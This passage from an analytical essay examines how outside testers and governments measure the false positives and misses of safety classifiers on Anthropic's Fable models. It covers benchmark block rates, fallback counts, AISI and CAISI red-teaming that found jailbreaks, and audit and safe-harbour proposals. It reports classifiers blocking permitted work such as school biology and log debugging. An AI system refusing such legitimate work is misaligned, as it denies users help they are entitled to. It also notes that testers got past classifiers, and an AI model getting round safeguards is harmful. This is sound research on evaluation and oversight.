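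The overall rate of 36% has a 95% interval of roughly 28% to 45%. That interval isn't very meaningful, because the author chose the eight subjects and used the first 15 questions in each instead of drawing them at random. The same classifier would have scored far better with more mathematics and less medicine.

The results by subject are more informative, though 15 questions is a small sample:

| Subject | Blocked | What the sample supports |
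|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | A true rate of at least about 80% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | A high rate, not clearly lower than for school biology |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | Very roughly a third to four-fifths |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | Very roughly a third to three-quarters |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | Any rate up to about 20% |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | Any rate up to about 7% |

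The author's main finding is that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology. With samples this small, a gap that size would arise by chance about one time in ten if the true rates were equal. The claim that it blocked most school biology is much better supported. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology questions, which fits what Anthropic said it intended.

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so neither the questions nor the test software was enough to cause a block. That comparison does not measure safety, because a model with no classifier would also have answered all 120.

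### Results that expire

Anthropic has revised Fable's classifiers several times since June, sometimes without changing the model's name, so the June results no longer apply to the current classifiers.

Outside testers can gather evidence of a classifier's effects by repeating the same tests after it is added. Mercor, a company that runs benchmarks of professional work, tested Fable 5 in June and again after Anthropic added its cybersecurity classifier in July. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the model's score on a software engineering test fell from about 65.5% to 54.8%. Almost all of the loss came from tasks that involve diagnosing faults from a running system's logs and measurements, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The score on agent tasks such as legal and financial work barely changed.

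This is the best outside evidence of how much the July classifier disrupted programmers' work, which Anthropic never quantified. Anthropic's policy allows debugging and log analysis, so blocking either would be an error by the company's own standard.

Mercor didn't publish the number of fallbacks, though, and fallbacks may not explain the whole drop in score. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on the full test. If it did about as well on the diagnostic tasks, roughly four in five of those tasks would have had to go to Opus to lower the score that far. That seems high, and some of the drop may come from chance or from Opus doing poorly when it takes over in the middle of a task.

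Outside results also give some support to Anthropic's claim that it later cut false positives in cybersecurity. Anthropic had reported fallbacks on 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1. For the September model, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports fallbacks on 23 of 267 tasks in the same benchmark, or 8.6%. That is a fall of about 59%, close to the 60% that Anthropic announced. The match may be partly luck, since the two organisations may have run the test differently and Anthropic's 60% has a different baseline.

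The improvement was uneven. On SRE Bench, another of Vals AI's tests, a fallback model helped with 195 of Fable 5.1's 262 tasks, and counting those as failures cut the score from 22.90% to 10.69%. Artificial Analysis reported that fallbacks supplied about 4% of Fable 5.1's output tokens across its index. This can't be compared with the 8% from June, which was a share of tasks.

### Gaps that more benchmarks won't fill

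Outside testers never see real traffic, and their results depend on the software that connects the model to the task. In LatchBio's biology benchmarks, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of one set of tasks under an agent program called Pi and 16.8% under Claude Code. With Opus 5, refusals had been more common under Claude Code on most benchmarks. LatchBio could see that many refusals came only after the model had begun its analysis, but it had to guess from the timing which layer was responsible.

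Testers would have to send harmful requests as well as harmless ones to tell a better classifier from a looser one, but the harmful requests could get their accounts banned and might produce dangerous material. A public benchmark can't easily include such requests either, because developers could train on them and attackers could read them.

These counts also leave out hidden interventions. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI both published results on 9 June, when Fable 5's hidden safeguard was still active, so their fallback figures couldn't include any answers the safeguard had weakened.

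### What governments tested

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have had access that no benchmarking company gets. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the company gave them:

- early versions of its classifiers, before release
- models with every degree of protection, from none to the full set
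- documents on how the safeguards work and where they had already failed
- detailed content rules, including specific prohibited requests
- the classifiers' scores

The testers found several ways past the classifiers, some of which worked for many kinds of harmful request. Anthropic fixed specific weaknesses and, in one case, redesigned part of its system because a simple fix would have left it open to similar attacks. This is strong evidence that outside testing reduces the number of harmful requests that classifiers miss.

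Anthropic's account doesn't mention false positives. Each repair could have made the classifiers block more harmless requests. The testers had the content rules and the scores, so they could have checked for this by running a few thousand ordinary laboratory questions through the classifiers before and after each change.

Anthropic says CAISI tested both Fable 5's launch safeguards and their July replacements, but CAISI doesn't appear to have published its own report. The public therefore has only CAISI's verdict, relayed by Anthropic, that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", and no CAISI figure for the extra blocks on harmless coding requests.

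AISI publishes more, but its aims are similar. According to a UK government factsheet, AISI runs tests to find vulnerabilities in safeguards and security risks in models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested. It also found that, of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other for some kinds of harmful request.

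That is a valuable measure of progress, but a classifier can become harder to beat just by blocking more requests. If AISI had also given each model's false positive rate on a fixed set of harmless questions, readers could tell how much of the extra protection came from better classifiers. AISI also keeps much of its work private. Raconteur reported that AISI had tested 22 unnamed models but published only two detailed evaluations.

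The US National Nuclear Security Administration worked with Anthropic on a classifier that monitors conversations for signs of nuclear weapons development, and helped to measure its false positives. They tested it on hundreds of invented prompts. It caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

Those percentages imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4% of harmless prompts could still have flagged none of those 80. Anthropic found false positives once the classifier was running on real traffic, when events in the Middle East led more people to discuss nuclear weapons. A later stage that summarised groups of flagged conversations correctly classed them as harmless. The agency only supplied the indicators of risk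 and checked the labels, so only Anthropic saw real conversations.

### Access that others can withdraw

Governments test these models by agreement with the developers. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly withheld access to Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the UK's safety testing body. Kelly (2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*) described this as the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

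Later that month the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their new models Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from AISI until US authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, quotes a senior US official who said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, reports that the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that AISI would keep its pre-release access.

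To track errors over time, outside testers need to run the same test on every release. If they miss one model, they can't tell whether a change in false positives came with that model or the next.

### The access an audit would need

An auditor who wanted to measure both kinds of error would need four things, and outsiders have already had some of them.

| Access | What the auditor could check | Have outsiders had it? |
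|---|---|---|
| The written policy and labelling rule | Whether a block was a mistake or intended | Yes, AISI and CAISI had detailed rules |
| Verdicts and scores from each layer | Which layer made the mistake, and how close the score was | Partly, since they saw classifier scores |
| A random sample of blocked and unblocked traffic | Precision and recall in real use | No public example for Fable |
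| Notice of changes, with old versions kept available | Whether an old result still holds | CAISI tested two versions of Fable's safeguards |

Access to sampled traffic is the hardest to arrange because users' conversations are private. Asking users for permission would help, but people who agree may differ from those who don't, and attackers would presumably decline.

A developer could instead have its own staff label the sample and let the auditor recheck part of it in a secure room on the company's premises, so that few users' conversations leave the company. If the auditor relabels 300 requests chosen at random and agrees with every label, the staff probably mislabelled no more than about 1% of the sample. The auditor would still need to pick the sample from a complete, numbered log, because a developer that picks it could leave out embarrassing blocks.

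Announcing changes is the easiest way for developers to help outside testers. If developers kept a public log with the date of each new classifier, policy or threshold, testers would know when to repeat their work. Developers could do this without revealing anything about how the safeguards operate.

### Retention and customer-held logs

Auditing traffic requires a stored record of it. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days, including those of business customers who had previously used its models with no retention. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that serious misuse may be spread over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and then discards it will miss the pattern.

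Keeping requests for thirty days allows enough time to audit the current classifier but makes it harder to compare versions. If Anthropic deleted June's requests on schedule, an auditor who arrived in August could no longer run them through the July classifier. The company would have had to set aside a protected sample before the classifier changed.

Data retention is also why ARC Prize, an independent nonprofit that tests models on abstract puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. It keeps the puzzles secret so that developers can't train on them, and says it requires every provider it tests to agree to retain no data. In July it did publish another Anthropic model's results on its semi-private tasks, in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), so it evidently objected to Fable's terms and not to the company.

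A false positive audit would have the same difficulty. A developer that kept the auditor's harmless questions could train its classifier to allow exactly those questions, which would improve the classifier's score without helping other users. The auditor could pay specialists to write new questions for each round, but that is expensive.

In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as its answer for businesses. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still look for misuse, but they send flags to the customer, whose staff decide what happened. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention.

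Letting customers hold their own logs helps confidentiality, and a bank's own staff may be better than Anthropic's at recognising the bank's legitimate work. But it scatters the evidence an auditor needs. Suppose 40% of all blocks happen in accounts whose logs the customers hold, and an auditor finds that half of the remaining blocks were mistakes. The overall share of mistakes could be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

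Customers could close most of that gap without showing anyone their data if each labeled a random sample of its own blocked requests by a common rule and shared only the totals. Anthropic says it designed the system with more than 100 customers, which Help Net Security describes as a self-selected group of large buyers. Their main concern was who could see their data, and in the announced design Anthropic does not ask them to report mistaken blocks.

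### Accredited auditors

Under proposals for accredited auditors, a small number of approved firms would get access that the public can't have. A developer could share its content rules and traffic samples with people who had passed security checks and accepted penalties for leaks. Miles Brundage's institute, AVERI, promotes audits of this kind.

A common objection is that a developer who pays for its own audit could choose the firm least likely to embarrass it, as companies have sometimes done when hiring financial auditors. A regulator could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on all frontier developers. The shortage of qualified people may be harder to fix. An auditor of a biology classifier has to understand virology, statistics and machine learning, and many people who understand all three already work for the developers or for governments.

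Europe has part of such a system. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms and search engines pay for an independent audit at least once a year, and it will apply to ChatGPT's search features. These audits check whether a company has met its duties under the Act. They would cover mistaken blocks only if the company had to include those blocks in its assessment of risks to users' rights, and it is unsettled whether it does.

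Requiring accreditation for all testing would do harm. Much of what the public knows about Fable's false positives came from benchmarking companies, biologists and an anonymous website, and none of them needed approval. Only approved auditors should have access to private traffic, but there is no good reason to stop others from testing a product that anyone can buy.

### Protection for independent researchers

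Testing without approval is risky because a careful test of false positives looks much like an attack. If a researcher sends 2,000 harmless questions about toxins from one account and rewords each one that the classifier blocks, the developer may warn or ban the account. OpenAI also applies stricter settings to accounts it considers risky, so the researcher's later questions could go through a different safeguard from the earlier ones, which would make the measurement unreliable.

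In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and protect their accounts from suspension. The US Justice Department already tells federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main computer crime law. But that policy doesn't bind the companies, and it may not cover research on excessive blocking, which isn't clearly a security flaw.

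Developers fear that attackers would claim the same protection as researchers. This is fairly easy to prevent in tests for false positives. Researchers could deposit their questions with a university or an auditor before the test, and the protection would cover only those questions. An expert could confirm that the questions were harmless. The developer's engineers shouldn't learn which accounts belong to researchers until the test is over, because they could treat those accounts more leniently.

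Research on misses needs stricter rules, because a successful test produces what the safeguards exist to prevent. Security researchers have long used coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the company privately and gives it time to fix it. AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have studied how to adapt this to AI safeguards. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. It has also promised to monitor the main channels for such reports around the clock.

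Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would consider how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. The bypass that led to Fable's suspension would have scored low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work. With an agreed scale, programmers might therefore have had fewer requests wrongly blocked by the July classifier.

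Researchers who find mistaken blocks have no comparable programme. A developer could start one cheaply by accepting batches of harmless questions that its classifier blocks, having experts confirm that they are harmless, and paying for those that reveal a new pattern. Researchers would mostly submit the mistakes that are easiest to find, so the results couldn't be used to estimate an error rate. But the payments would give outsiders some reason to look for mistaken blocks, which government testers have mostly not studied.
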